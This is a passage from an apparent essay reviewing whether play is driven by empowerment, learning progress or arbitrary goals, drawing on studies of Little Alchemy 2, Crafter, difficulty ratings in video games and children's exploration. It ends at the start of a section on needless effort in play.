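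Chu and Schulz suggest that the reward of play may be tied to thinking rather than learning. Someone who explored only where she expected to learn something would miss whatever she had no reason to expect, and arbitrary goals would lead her to try things she would otherwise have ignored. They acknowledge that this is speculative, but if they are right, play is very useful and may even help people learn in the long run. Chu and colleagues also say that plans and ideas can outlast the motives behind them and pass from one generation to the next. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O’Reilly argue that another apparently irrational habit, sticking to a chosen goal, is similarly useful because it saves mental effort, protects a person from distraction and keeps her motivated while rewards are far off.

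The theory of foolish goals is an argument only against the claim that players are after control or information. Even if the theory is right, play could still have a function, and a formula could still describe it. For example, an engineer could try to reward an agent for the variety of plans it thinks up.

### A rule that removes options

The conflict with option counting is easiest to see on the floor of square tiles, where an agent in the open has five outcomes one step ahead. Now let the agent be a child who declares that the tiles to her north and east are lava. If she keeps to her rule, she has three outcomes left:

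log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits without the rule

log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with it

She would score the same 1.58 bits in a corner, where walls would block two of her moves. Measured one step ahead, inventing a game therefore lowers her score as much as walking into a corner. Over two steps, her possible outcomes fall from 13 to eight, because she can't reach the two lava tiles or the three tiles behind them.

Empowerment is a maximum over the agent's choices, so a rule that only forbids choices can never raise it. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore have no reason to adopt such a rule and some reason to avoid it.

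A defender can reply that this calculation treats the rule as a physical barrier, although the child is able to step on the lava. If she does, she breaks the rule, and the state description should include that. If it lists both her position and whether she has touched lava, one step again gives five outcomes, three with the rule intact and two with it broken.

Two steps give 16 outcomes. She can reach eight tiles without touching lava and eight after touching it, and three tiles are in both groups. She can reach the north-west tile safely by going west and then north, or across lava by going north and then west. She can reach the south-east tile safely by going south and then east, or across lava by going east and then south. She can end on her starting tile by staying there or by stepping on the lava and coming back. Because these three tiles count twice, the total is three higher than on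 the bare floor. An agent standing beside a ball gets the same total, so on this description an imaginary patch of lava scores as high as a toy.

The gain appears only in games of two steps or more, since one step can't bring the child to the same tile in two different ways. A record of whether she has broken the rule adds at most one bit, because it at most doubles the number of outcomes. A record of points or of the order in which she visited the tiles could add more.

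Under the reply, the child also has a reason to obey the rule. Once she touches the lava, the record can't change back, so on later turns she has only the 13 outcomes of the bare floor. An agent acting to keep its options open would stand next to the lava and never step on it. Children playing this game do something similar, although they also try to get across the room.

A model of the game could also reasonably stop tracking the child's position once the child breaks the rule, because in many games a player who does that is out. Every way of losing would then become a single outcome.

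| How the model describes the lava | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 13 outcomes, 3.70 bits |
| The child can't step on it | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 8 outcomes, 3.00 bits |
| The child can, and the state records it | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 16 outcomes, 4.00 bits |
| The child can, and is then out | 4 outcomes, 2.00 bits | 9 outcomes, 3.17 bits |

### Who writes the state description

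The floor and the lava are the same in the last three rows of the table, but over two steps the game gives the child more options in one row and fewer in the other two. The result depends on which features the modeller chose to list.

The defender's choice of features need not be arbitrary. In Klyubin and colleagues' simulation, a movable box counted only if the agent could sense it, so the defender can reasonably list whatever the player notices. A child who shouts "you touched it!" when her brother's heel lands on the wrong tile is keeping track of the lava. Researchers could check what players track before calculating anything, for instance by seeing whether they notice violations and start again after them.

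But the child keeps track of the lava only because she is playing. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that setting a goal changes how a person represents states, actions and rewards. In their example, a slalom skier has to attend to gates that someone skiing for the view can ignore. If the goal determines the list of features, the list can't explain why the person adopted the goal. Before the child invented the lava, there was no rule to break, so the three extra outcomes did not exist.

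If people invented rules to gain such distinctions, as the defender might answer, almost any rule would do. A game where the child must touch the two tiles scores as high as one where she must avoid them, since the model records the same fact in both. More rules would be better still. A record of every move would give the child 25 outcomes over two steps, or 4.64 bits, whether or not she was playing. But the people who made up games for Davidson and colleagues were much more selective and kept returning to a small set of familiar parts. Something other than the number of distinguishable outcomes must have made those games attractive.

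Given this reply, option counting is still useful for a limited purpose. Once people have settled the rules of a game, the measure can help explain why they prefer some positions to others, as it does in Othello, but it doesn't explain why they took up the game. If the defender adds features whenever a game scores badly, no game could count against the theory, and it would explain nothing specific to play. To avoid this, the defender would have to choose the features beforehand, using evidence of what players notice, and accept that some popular games may still score lower than a bare floor.

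## Whether people at play choose what opens more options

In the computer game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and water make steam, earth and fire make lava, and a player can eventually make life, a human or a ninja. The game offers no reward beyond the new elements, which players keep permanently. Its rules fix which combinations make which elements, so a researcher can count the options each element opens without first having to decide which features of the situation matter, as they would with the imaginary lava.

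In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of 29,493 people who started playing in June 2019. Together they tried 4,691,033 combinations. The average player tried 158 and ended up with 51 of the game's 720 elements, and nine players found them all.

Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of distinct elements it can lead to when combined with others. A human leads to 83 elements, including love and hacker, whereas an alien leads only to a UFO. Combining life with clay, which makes a human, is much more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien. This count ranks the elements in the same order as a channel capacity in bits would, because the same pair always gives the same result.

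Players can't see these counts, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what somebody might guess from the meanings of the words. They trained one neural network to predict whether two elements would combine and another to predict what they would make. The value of combining A and B is then

value(A, B) = P(success) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. Suppose the networks give a pair a 50 per cent chance of working, and if it works, an 80 per cent chance of making a human and a 20 per cent chance of making an alien. The value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3. A pair that is certain to make an alien has a value of 1.

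The main alternative to empowerment was uncertainty, which is higher for elements the player has seldom used. Brändle and colleagues compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have tried instead, and calculated how much each measure helped predict the choice. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22, though the analysis could not fully distinguish a preference for uncertainty from random choice.

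Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others. Empowerment also helped predict when they would stop. They were more likely to continue if the elements they had just made were empowering (a weight of 0.41), but less likely if their last attempts had merely succeeded (−0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to "end on a high", quitting soon after discovering an element that leads to few others.

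This is strong evidence that something like empowerment predicts what people do at play, because there were many players, and they were unpaid and free to leave. It is less clear whether they acted this way because they wanted more options.

### Options or success

Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs in Little Alchemy 2 (about 1.3 per cent) make anything. A random pair will therefore usually fail and open no options, so a player who cared only about making something that works would tend to choose pairs with a higher empowerment value than random ones.

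Brändle and colleagues checked this by matching successful choices with random pairs that would also have succeeded, and failed choices with random pairs that would also have failed. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.38, because the analysis used the game's true counts instead of the networks' predictions, but it suggests that much of the original effect came from players wanting combinations to work. In another check, which kept the networks and controlled for the predicted chance of success, the weight was 0.12.

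Even the remaining effect could have another explanation. The game's designer gave the human 83 descendants, presumably because humans suggest so many ideas. A player who finds humans more interesting than aliens would make the same choices as one who wants more options. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test players' own goals, and that a player who wants to make a solar cell would probably take a different path from one who wants chicken soup.

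To find out whether players rely on what names and pictures mean, Brändle and colleagues built two smaller games with the same rules. Tiny Alchemy had ordinary names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Phrime".

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements found | 89 | 28 |
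| Weight of empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight of uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The preference for empowering elements disappeared in Tiny Pixels, which shows that it depends on knowledge players bring to the game, not on the game's structure alone. These players may still have wanted options, but they could hardly guess which elements would open them.

Players of both small games received ten cents for each new element. An element that leads to 83 others is useful to anyone paid per discovery, whether or not they enjoy having options. Brändle and colleagues point out that paid and unpaid players behaved similarly. This similarity supports the method, but it also makes a liking for options hard to distinguish from an efficient search for new elements.

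Language models provide another reason for doubt. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested how well four models discover elements in Little Alchemy 2. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, people found 42, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. The weight of empowerment was higher for o1 than for people, and close to zero for the other models. Because the best player had the highest weight while carrying out an assigned task, the weight may measure how well a player plans for discoveries, whatever the player's reason for wanting them.

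Children, who play more than anyone, seem to rely on empowerment less than adults do. Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, found that children playing the alchemy game were less likely than adults to choose empowering combinations and relied more on uncertainty. The difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that children use a different strategy, rather than having different ideas about what the elements mean. One would expect the pursuit of options to grow stronger with age if it is a skill in playing this kind of game, but that would be odd if it were what makes an activity play.

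### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Crafter is a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which a player moves around a grid, finds food and water, fights monsters and makes tools. The player can make a pickaxe from wood, then use it to dig coal. When the character dies, the player starts again in a new world with nothing. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 26 children aged eight to twelve and 24 adults play it for up to 20 minutes. They explained the controls but gave no goal and showed no score. The children still took more than 1,300 actions each on average, and the adults more than 2,700.

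Lidayan and colleagues also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. NovelD received a reward inspired by information gain, APT received one for visiting varied states, and a third kind received points for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. A fourth kind acted at random. They did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it on this scale would have taken too much computing power. *From Curiosity to Competence* compares empowerment-seeking agents with others, but only in much smaller worlds and without human players.

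They then calculated three quantities from the record of each player's game. Entropy measures how varied the player's states were:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of the player's time spent in state s. For information gain, they counted how often the player had tried each action in each state. After N tries, the player has collected log(1 + N) of information about that action. With logarithms to base 2, the first try adds one bit, the second adds 0.58 and the tenth adds 0.14. They divided the information gained in each life by the number of actions taken, and averaged the result over all the player's lives. This measure rewards trying things seldom tried, even if nothing happens.

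For empowerment, Lidayan and colleagues used the player's own record to estimate what each action does in each state. They calculated the channel capacity one step ahead and added up the results:

total empowerment = Σ E(s)

To keep the number of states manageable, Lidayan and colleagues described each state only by what the player was facing, what they were carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. The researchers also left out actions that only moved the player.

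Adults who reached more achievements scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not information gain. In the preprint, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported no link between achievements and information gain in adults either, so the link in adults may depend on details of the analysis. The adults explored further than the agents trained on intrinsic rewards, while the children did about as well as NovelD on every score except how much of the map they covered.

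Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke often enough to analyse, those who devoted more of their remarks to goals, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life. The correlation was strong (0.80), but the sample was very small. Setting goals may have helped them, as the third view would suggest, or children who were already more absorbed in the game may have talked more about what they wanted. The share of remarks that were questions had no significant link to exploration.

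### What a sum over states measures

A player's total empowerment is the number of states they have visited multiplied by their average empowerment, or control, in those states. If one player visits 40 states and another visits 80, and both average 1.5 bits per state, their totals are 60 and 120 bits. The second player has twice the total without having preferred states that offer more control.

Achievements add new states almost by definition here. The state description includes what the player is carrying, so a player who digs up coal can reach states that a player without coal can't. Part of the correlation between empowerment and achievement therefore comes from how the total is calculated.

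This may also explain a pattern that Lidayan and colleagues found over time. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They suggest that variety guides people early on and control becomes more important later. But a player who simply kept finding new states, with no change of motive, would produce much the same pattern:

| States visited equally often | Entropy | Total empowerment at 1.5 bits per state |
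|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 15 bits |
| 20 | 4.32 bits | 30 bits |
| 40 | 5.32 bits | 60 bits |
| 80 | 6.32 bits | 120 bits |

Each doubling adds one bit to the entropy but doubles the total empowerment.

The estimates add to the problem. After a single try, an action appears always to have the same outcome, even if that outcome was luck. Lidayan and colleagues treat untried actions as equally likely to lead to any state, and say this corresponds to low empowerment. But if there are 100 states, an agent that has tried only one action in a state already scores about 0.96 bits there, because that action's outcome is easy to distinguish from the scattered outcomes assumed for the untried ones. An agent can therefore build up a large total by briefly visiting many states.

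The NovelD agent scored higher on empowerment than the children did, although its reward did not include empowerment. This confirms that a high total need not come from seeking control. People may still seek control in Crafter. Lidayan and colleagues could test this by checking whether successful players have higher average empowerment per state or, as in the alchemy study, whether players choose the more empowering of their available moves.

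### An earlier comparison

An earlier study calculated empowerment without summing it over states, and found that it correlated less with similarity to human players than entropy or information gain did. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded up to seven kinds of agent in each of three Atari games and a Minecraft task, 26 combinations in all. They measured each agent's similarity to human players by dividing the number of distinct images that both had seen by the number that either had seen. This similarity correlated at 0.89 with entropy, 0.79 with information gain, 0.67 with the agents' scores at the assigned tasks and 0.66 with empowerment.

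Matusch and colleagues weighted each situation by how often the agent was in it, so visiting more situations did not automatically raise the score. They also measured the control an agent used instead of the most it could have had. This measure differs from the one in Crafter, and it can favour aimless activity. In Breakout, where nearly every action moves the paddle, the agent that acted at random scored highest.

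However, this comparison has its own bias, because an agent that sees more distinct images will usually have higher entropy and also tend to share more images with people. Matusch and colleagues also shrank each screen to 64 squares in four shades of grey, which may have hidden much of what players were trying to control. Their result is a good reason not to treat empowerment as the established winner, but it is weak evidence about whether people enjoy variety more than control, because it compares what agents and people saw, not what they chose.

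### Which toy would you keep?

Yiu and colleagues asked about play directly, in an experiment to test Gopnik's idea that seeking control and learning causes go together. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The first machine always made the same size of star. The second made a big, medium or small star, depending on whether the original went into its big, medium or small slot. The third made stars of random sizes, whichever slot was used.

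The second machine is the most empowering because it offers both variety and control, and people recognised what it was good for. When asked to make an extra small star with newly added slots, 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children picked the right slot on the right machine, compared with the third expected from guessing among the machines. They could also transfer the pattern to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. In another experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let people control size and the other brightness, and most people chose the machine that controlled the feature they needed.

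Yiu and colleagues then asked which of the first three machines people would keep. For work that involved making new things, 75 per cent of adults and 49 per cent of children wanted the one that offered control and variety. For play, the figures fell to 59 and 31 per cent, and both groups became more interested in the random machine. Children's choices for play were split about evenly among the three.

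People chose the most empowering toy less often for play than for work, which counts against the view that play is the pursuit of control. The evidence isn't decisive, because each person made a single imaginary choice and nobody played with the machine they picked. The even split among children may also mean that they had no strong preference or found the question confusing. Still, learning doesn't explain the appeal of the random machine very well either, because the children had already watched it make all three sizes and no amount of practice would let them predict the next one. Perhaps they liked not knowing what would come out.

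### Flow without control

Uncertainty about the result also matters for flow, the absorbed state that Csikszentmihalyi described. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) proposes that flow increases with the mutual information between the means a person uses and the end the person wants. In a dart game, the means could be hitting the bullseye and the end winning a prize. The mutual information is high if the result is hard to foresee before the throw but clear once the dart has landed.

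The quantity that Melnikoff and colleagues connect with flow resembles empowerment, but it is not maximized over the player's choices. Suppose a player wins a prize for every hit and never for a miss. The quantity is one bit for a player who hits half the time, 0.72 bits for one who hits 80 per cent of the time, and zero for one who never misses. But if the player who never misses could also miss on purpose, she would have one bit of empowerment. Mastery therefore lowers the quantity without reducing the player's control.

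The researchers tested the theory with a game in which people pressed the space bar to light a tile before it disappeared. Lighting it changed the chance of a ten-cent jackpot. They secretly controlled the hits by showing each tile for either 750 milliseconds, which is easily long enough, or 250, which is almost always too short. In two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, those who played versions with higher mutual information found them more immersive and engaging. In the second experiment, people also tended to choose the version with more mutual information when asked which they would play again, although mutual information did not significantly affect their enjoyment ratings. In a later experiment with 941 people, mutual information increased flow for those who played but not for those who only watched.

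A third experiment separated mutual information from the feeling of control. Half the attempts hit the tile and won the jackpot. Misses cost nothing in one version, two cents in another, and either nothing or two cents at random in a third. The random version had 1.5 bits of mutual information, and the others had one bit each. The random version also produced the most flow, even though players couldn't influence which kind of miss they got.

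In the last experiment, Melnikoff and colleagues had 397 people play Rock, Paper, Scissors and a game called Odds vs. Evens against a computer that chose at random. People found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable. The theory predicted this because Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely results and Odds vs. Evens has two. Empowerment does not predict the difference, because a player's empowerment over the result is zero in both games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, she wins a third of the time whichever hand she shows, so her choice carries no information about whether she will win.

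These experiments suggest that people enjoy acting and then finding out what happens. They are weaker evidence that adults maximise empowerment, which is what Lidayan and colleagues cite them to show. The players also won and lost small sums of money, so it is unclear how far the results apply to play without stakes.

### How to separate options from progress

Little Alchemy 2 and Crafter cannot show whether people like having options or like making progress, because the two largely go together in both games. In Little Alchemy 2, players progress only by making new things, so an element that opens many options is also likely to lead to many discoveries. Players keep everything they make, so they never have to give up an option to get something new. In Crafter, tools use up materials and death empties the inventory, but progress still consists largely of making things that allow the player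 to make more.

A small change to the alchemy game could test this. The screen would show one object at a time, and players would decide what appears by using one of four workbenches. Some benches would make objects the player already has, and others would make new ones.

| Workbench | New objects | Choices at the first step | Empowerment one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty familiar objects | 0 | 20 | 4.32 bits |
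| Three new objects | 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Six new objects in any order | 6 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Six new objects in a fixed order | 6 | 1 | 0 bits |

Players would first choose between a bench with twenty familiar objects and one with three new objects. Players who prefer options should choose the familiar objects, while those who prefer progress should choose the new ones. This holds even if the state description also records which new objects the player has made, because the smaller bench would then have at most 12 outcomes.

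The two benches with six new objects offer the same progress, but only one lets players choose the order. Players who care only about making new things should have no preference between the benches, while those who like having options should prefer the one with free choice. The researchers could then remove new objects from that bench, one at a time, until players switched to the fixed order. If players still preferred four new objects in any order to six in a fixed order, the freedom to choose would be worth at least two discoveries to them.

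In a fair test, players would know in advance what each bench can make, so that curiosity about the rules did not affect their choice. The researchers would also have to swap the objects between benches for different players, in case people chose a bench only to get the dragon. Players should be unpaid and free to stop, and they should include both children and adults, since the two groups differed in the alchemy game. If players gave up new objects to keep their freedom to choose, this would be much better evidence that people like having options than the existing games provide. If they switched to the fixed order as soon as it offered one more new object, the preference for empowering elements in Little Alchemy 2 would look more like a sensible way of making discoveries.

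## Whether enjoyment follows learning

Players of the alchemy game may have wanted discoveries more than options. Schmidhuber's theory goes further and equates fun with learning, a claim researchers can test. A player learns little from a level she nearly always completes, or from one where she never gets past the first jump.

Enjoyment should therefore peak at intermediate difficulty, disappear once the player has mastered the activity, and never arise where there is nothing to learn, as in betting on coin tosses. Most of the evidence is about the first prediction.

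### Ratings from three video games

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) looked for the peak in three games whose players build levels for one another. Robozzle players write short programs to steer a spaceship, Trackmania players race cars, and Super Mario Maker players run, jump and avoid enemies.

| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty | Measure of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
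| Robozzle | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Share of votes in favour |
| Trackmania | 138,662 | 614,770 | One of four categories, usually the creator's choice | Number of awards from players |
| Super Mario Maker | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who failed to finish | Share of players who gave a star |

In all three games, players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty, so enjoyment plotted against difficulty roughly forms an upside-down U. Two of the measures are weak. Robozzle players may call a level moderately hard because they enjoyed it, as Brändle and colleagues acknowledge. The Trackmania figure is a raw count of awards, so a track could score well just because many people drove on it.

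Super Mario Maker has the best measure of difficulty, based on more than 32 million attempts, but its data fit the prediction least well. Players liked levels of intermediate difficulty, but they also liked the easiest levels more than slightly harder ones. Perhaps they enjoy succeeding, whether or not they learn anything.

Levels were also most popular when their actual failure rate was close to what players would expect from the difficulty label. Creators choose one of four labels, and Brändle and colleagues took the average failure rate for each label as the expected rate, such as 15 per cent for the easiest label and 47 per cent for "normal". This result conflicts with some other theories of fun, in which players most enjoy reducing their errors faster than they expected. Under those theories, players should prefer levels that turn out easier than they look.

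The records contain little about individual players, so they can't show whether players were improving at the levels they liked. Brändle and her co-authors built two simpler games to examine learning more closely.

### Guessing numbers and opening tiles

In the guessing game, 98 people spent ten minutes with machines that produced numbers scattered around a fixed average. A machine's variance, which measures how widely its numbers scatter, was 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. People guessed each number before they saw it, and after three guesses they could switch to a new machine at any time. They received three dollars regardless of how much they played.

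Brändle and colleagues compared these people with a simulated learner that estimates each machine's average. After seeing a number x, it revises its estimate m by

m_new = m_old + K(x − m_old), where K = v / (v + σ²)

Here v is the learner's uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with each number, and σ² is the variance of the machine's numbers. If v starts at 10, K is 0.99 for the steadiest machine, so the learner learns almost everything from the first number. For the most erratic machine, K is 0.01, so the learner hardly revises its estimate. For a machine with a variance of 10, K is 0.50, then 0.33, then 0.25, so the revisions continue longer. The simulation counted the size of each revision as learning progress, and the learner left when a revision fell below 0.5. The learner stayed longest at machines of intermediate variance.

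People did too. On average, they made the most guesses at machines with a variance of 1, which are easier than the machines with variances of 10 and 100, where the simulated learner kept making sizeable revisions. This mismatch may not mean much, because the smooth curve Brändle and her co-authors fitted to people's guesses peaks at a variance of roughly 15, and the learner's peak depends on its initial uncertainty.

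A bigger problem is that the fitted curve is shallow. People made only about a tenth fewer guesses at the most erratic machines than at the peak of the curve, although the learner found out almost nothing from those machines. The three compulsory guesses explain part of this. But even at the steadiest machine, where repeating the last number would nearly always have brought them within one, people's guesses after the first missed by 7.6 on average. Some people were apparently not trying to predict anything, so the number of guesses is a doubtful measure of either learning or fun.

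Brändle and colleagues also collected more direct evidence by asking people, after each machine, to rate how much fun they were having from 1 to 7. They left these ratings out of their analysis because somebody who has just finished with a machine may be enjoying it less than at the start. This worry is reasonable, but without the ratings, the experiment measures how long people stayed rather than how much they enjoyed themselves.

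In the second game, 44 people opened tiles on grids of 900 and saw how many points each tile was worth. Neighbouring tiles on a smooth grid have similar values, so a few tiles are enough to predict most of the rest, while a tile on a rough grid reveals almost nothing about its neighbours. A simulated learner kept improving longest on grids of intermediate smoothness, but people opened the most tiles on somewhat smoother grids and lost interest only on the smoothest.

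Players also opened more tiles on grids with higher values, even though the points were not added to a total and earned them nothing. They could learn no more from a grid with tiles worth 35 to 75 points than from the same grid with 30 points taken off every tile, so learning progress can't explain this preference. A liking for success can explain it, and would also explain why the easiest Super Mario levels are popular.

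### Choosing what to practise

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose between things they could learn and something they could not. In an online game, 382 adults guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families, and for one family the answer was random. After 15 required guesses about each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family before each guess. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and told the other to choose as they wished.

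| What determined a monster's favourite food | Share of choices, free group | Share of choices, group told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its only varying feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| One of two varying features | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| A combination of two features | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Nothing (random) | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The people preparing for a test spent the most time on the family that had no pattern to find, while those who were free to choose preferred the easiest family. Neither group favoured the families of intermediate difficulty. Still, nearly a third of the free group mastered all three learnable families without being asked.

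Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from how well they were doing with each family and how much their results were changing:

U = w_C × C + w_P × P

Here U is how attractive a family is, C is the share of the last 15 guesses that were correct, and P is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The weights w_C and w_P show how much each quantity matters to that person. For 74 per cent of the free group, the formula with both quantities predicted choices better than a formula with only one. Choosing by progress also seemed to help people learn. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often.

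This is good evidence that adults notice their progress and that some of them follow it. It does not show that people generally prefer progress, because the formula also fits well when someone avoids progress and w_P is negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight of progress in the free group was only 0.08, and it varied greatly from person to person. The weight of being correct was higher, at 0.26, so people in this group leaned towards what they could already do.

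Young children may also follow learning progress. For *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 children play hide-and-seek on a large touchscreen. Three characters hid behind a hedge, and the children tapped where they expected one of them to reappear. Each character had a favourite spot but strayed from it by varying amounts and sometimes moved to a new one. The children could switch characters at any time and won nothing for a correct guess.

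Poli and colleagues used each child's taps to estimate how much the child could expect to improve with each character. When children switched, they tended to pick the character that offered more expected progress, and the one they had played with less. The size of their expected errors made no significant difference. Children who got better at the game were more likely to stay with a character while they were improving, whereas those who did worse tended to stick with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues suggest that children may be attracted to familiar situations because they feel in control of them.

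The effect of expected progress was only just statistically significant, and the children did not improve on average during the game, which lasted about four minutes. The analysis also left out 15 children who had not played at least ten rounds with every character. The calculations required this, but it excluded any child who found a favourite and stayed with it, a kind of player the theory has trouble explaining.

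### Other explanations of the peak

Even a perfect upside-down U would not show that learning is what people enjoy. Theories based on challenge, achievement or novelty predict the same curve, as does Csikszentmihalyi's account of flow. People may instead enjoy the suspense of not knowing whether they will win, which would fit the experiments of Melnikoff and colleagues. They would then prefer levels of medium difficulty even if they never got better at them.

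Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, controlled the difficulty for each player separately. They designed a board game, Explorers vs Owls, in which players collect coins from tiles that turn to lava behind them. They also designed a computer opponent that, instead of playing as well as it could, aimed to lose by 15 points to some players, draw with others, and beat the rest by 15. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and 311 people each played a short tutorial and two full games.

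| Opponent's aim | Players who won their last game | Average enjoyment (out of 49) | Players who chose another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lose | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| To draw | 12.8% | 38.2 | 29% |
| To win | 5.9% | 37.5 | 30% |

The differences in enjoyment and willingness to play again were not statistically significant. People who lost nearly every time enjoyed the game about as much as people who always won, and people in even matches enjoyed it no more than either group.

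The opponent adapted to each player, so players' results hardly changed from one game to the next. Brändle and colleagues cite the experiment in support of learning progress because the preference for intermediate difficulty disappeared once people lost the sense of getting better. But people still rated the game highly, and about a quarter of them played again after they had earned their payment. If fun is learning progress, removing the progress should have made the game dull at every difficulty.

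A defender can answer that the players were still learning, since the experiment held only their results steady. A player who improved met a stronger opponent, so her score stayed the same while her skill rose. The game was also new to her, and she played it for only about seven minutes. Cutting and colleagues say that this novelty may have hidden other effects, and they had no comparison group with a non-adaptive opponent.

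In *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, Deterding and Cutting (2023) report a longer version of the experiment, in which 309 people played five matches each. Players recognised that matches were most balanced when the computer aimed for a draw, but balance did not affect how they behaved, and enjoyment and similar experiences did not consistently peak in those matches. These two experiments are a serious problem for theories of challenge, at least in short games, but they don't settle whether enjoyment depends on learning.

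### Playing what one has already mastered

Mastery is a better test, because the theory predicts that enjoyment will stop at that point. *Effectiveness of Serious Games as Digital Therapeutics*, a review of games designed to help children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, reports that children could lose interest in a game once they had mastered it.

But people also go back to games they know thoroughly. Brändle and colleagues mention people who enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube repeatedly, though they already know how. Adults reread favourite detective novels although they remember who did it, and a small child may ask for the same picture book every night and object if a parent skips a line. Knowing the book by heart, as she evidently does, seems to be part of the pleasure. Learning without enjoyment is just as familiar, for instance from studying for a boring exam.

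Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, note that Piaget and many other psychologists observed repetitive behavior in babies and toddlers. Pelz and Kidd recorded 105 children, from almost two years old to twelve, playing freely with a tablet game about cooking for monsters. They measured repetition by compressing the list of each child's actions like a computer file, since a repetitive list shrinks more. Toddlers explored less broadly than older children, whose play was more elaborate, even though the toddlers presumably had the most left to learn about the game's kitchen.

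One reply from defenders of learning progress is that a repeated activity still brings small gains, as it may for the child on the slide. This is plausible for toddlers, who are clumsy at almost everything. It is less plausible for an expert who is still cutting tenths of a second from her time with a Rubik's Cube, because bigger gains are more fun according to the theory. If she is improving by one per cent a month, the theory predicts that she will switch to a puzzle she has never tried. She may also be unable to notice such slow progress, and it is hard to see how she could enjoy a gain she can't detect.

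Another reply is that people forget. Ten and colleagues, like the designers of autotelic agents, gave a fall in performance the same weight as a rise when they measured learning progress. Forgetting could explain why somebody returns to a childhood video game after ten years, but not why a child wants the same picture book two nights in a row, when she has forgotten none of it.

The third reply is that every deal of solitaire is different, so even an expert has to work out how to play each one. But she may not get any better at solitaire by doing so. A defender could count finding out how each deal ends as learning, but that would bring back the noisy-TV problem, which learning progress was meant to solve.

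All these cases are consistent with a more modest version of the theory, in which learning is one source of fun alongside success, suspense, familiarity and perhaps control. Brändle and colleagues come close to this position, since they found that expectations and success also matter. The modest version fits the evidence better, but it no longer defines fun, and it allows play to continue indefinitely after the player has stopped learning.

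### Holding learning at zero

To separate the two versions, researchers would need players who have stopped learning but whose game is otherwise as lively as before. They could use Explorers vs Owls for this if the opponent played at a fixed strength. People would play until their results had stayed level for several weeks, then face an opponent they beat about half the time. The researchers would also check that the players were no longer getting better at predicting the opponent's moves, to rule out the possibility that they enjoyed the game because of learning that their results didn't show.

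A second group would be new to the game and play an opponent that adapted to them, so that they also won about half the time. Occasional matches against a fixed opponent would confirm that they were improving. Both groups would play on a new board each time, rate their enjoyment during the game, and be able to stop at any time. Suspense would be the same for both groups, but only the newcomers would be learning. If fun is learning progress, the experienced players should find the game dull and leave. If they keep enjoying it for months without learning, the theory is wrong about what makes the game fun.

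## Whether players take on costs and rules that serve neither control nor learning

Somebody who can solve a Rubik's Cube without thinking may start doing it with one hand. Suits's idea of unnecessary obstacles and the theory of foolish goals both treat such behaviour as typical of play, but for a long time the evidence consisted mostly of examples. In 2019 and 2020, Chu and Schulz tested at an American children's museum whether preschoolers associate needless effort with play, and whether they go to such effort themselves. They knew of no earlier experiment on the question.

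### Which child is playing?

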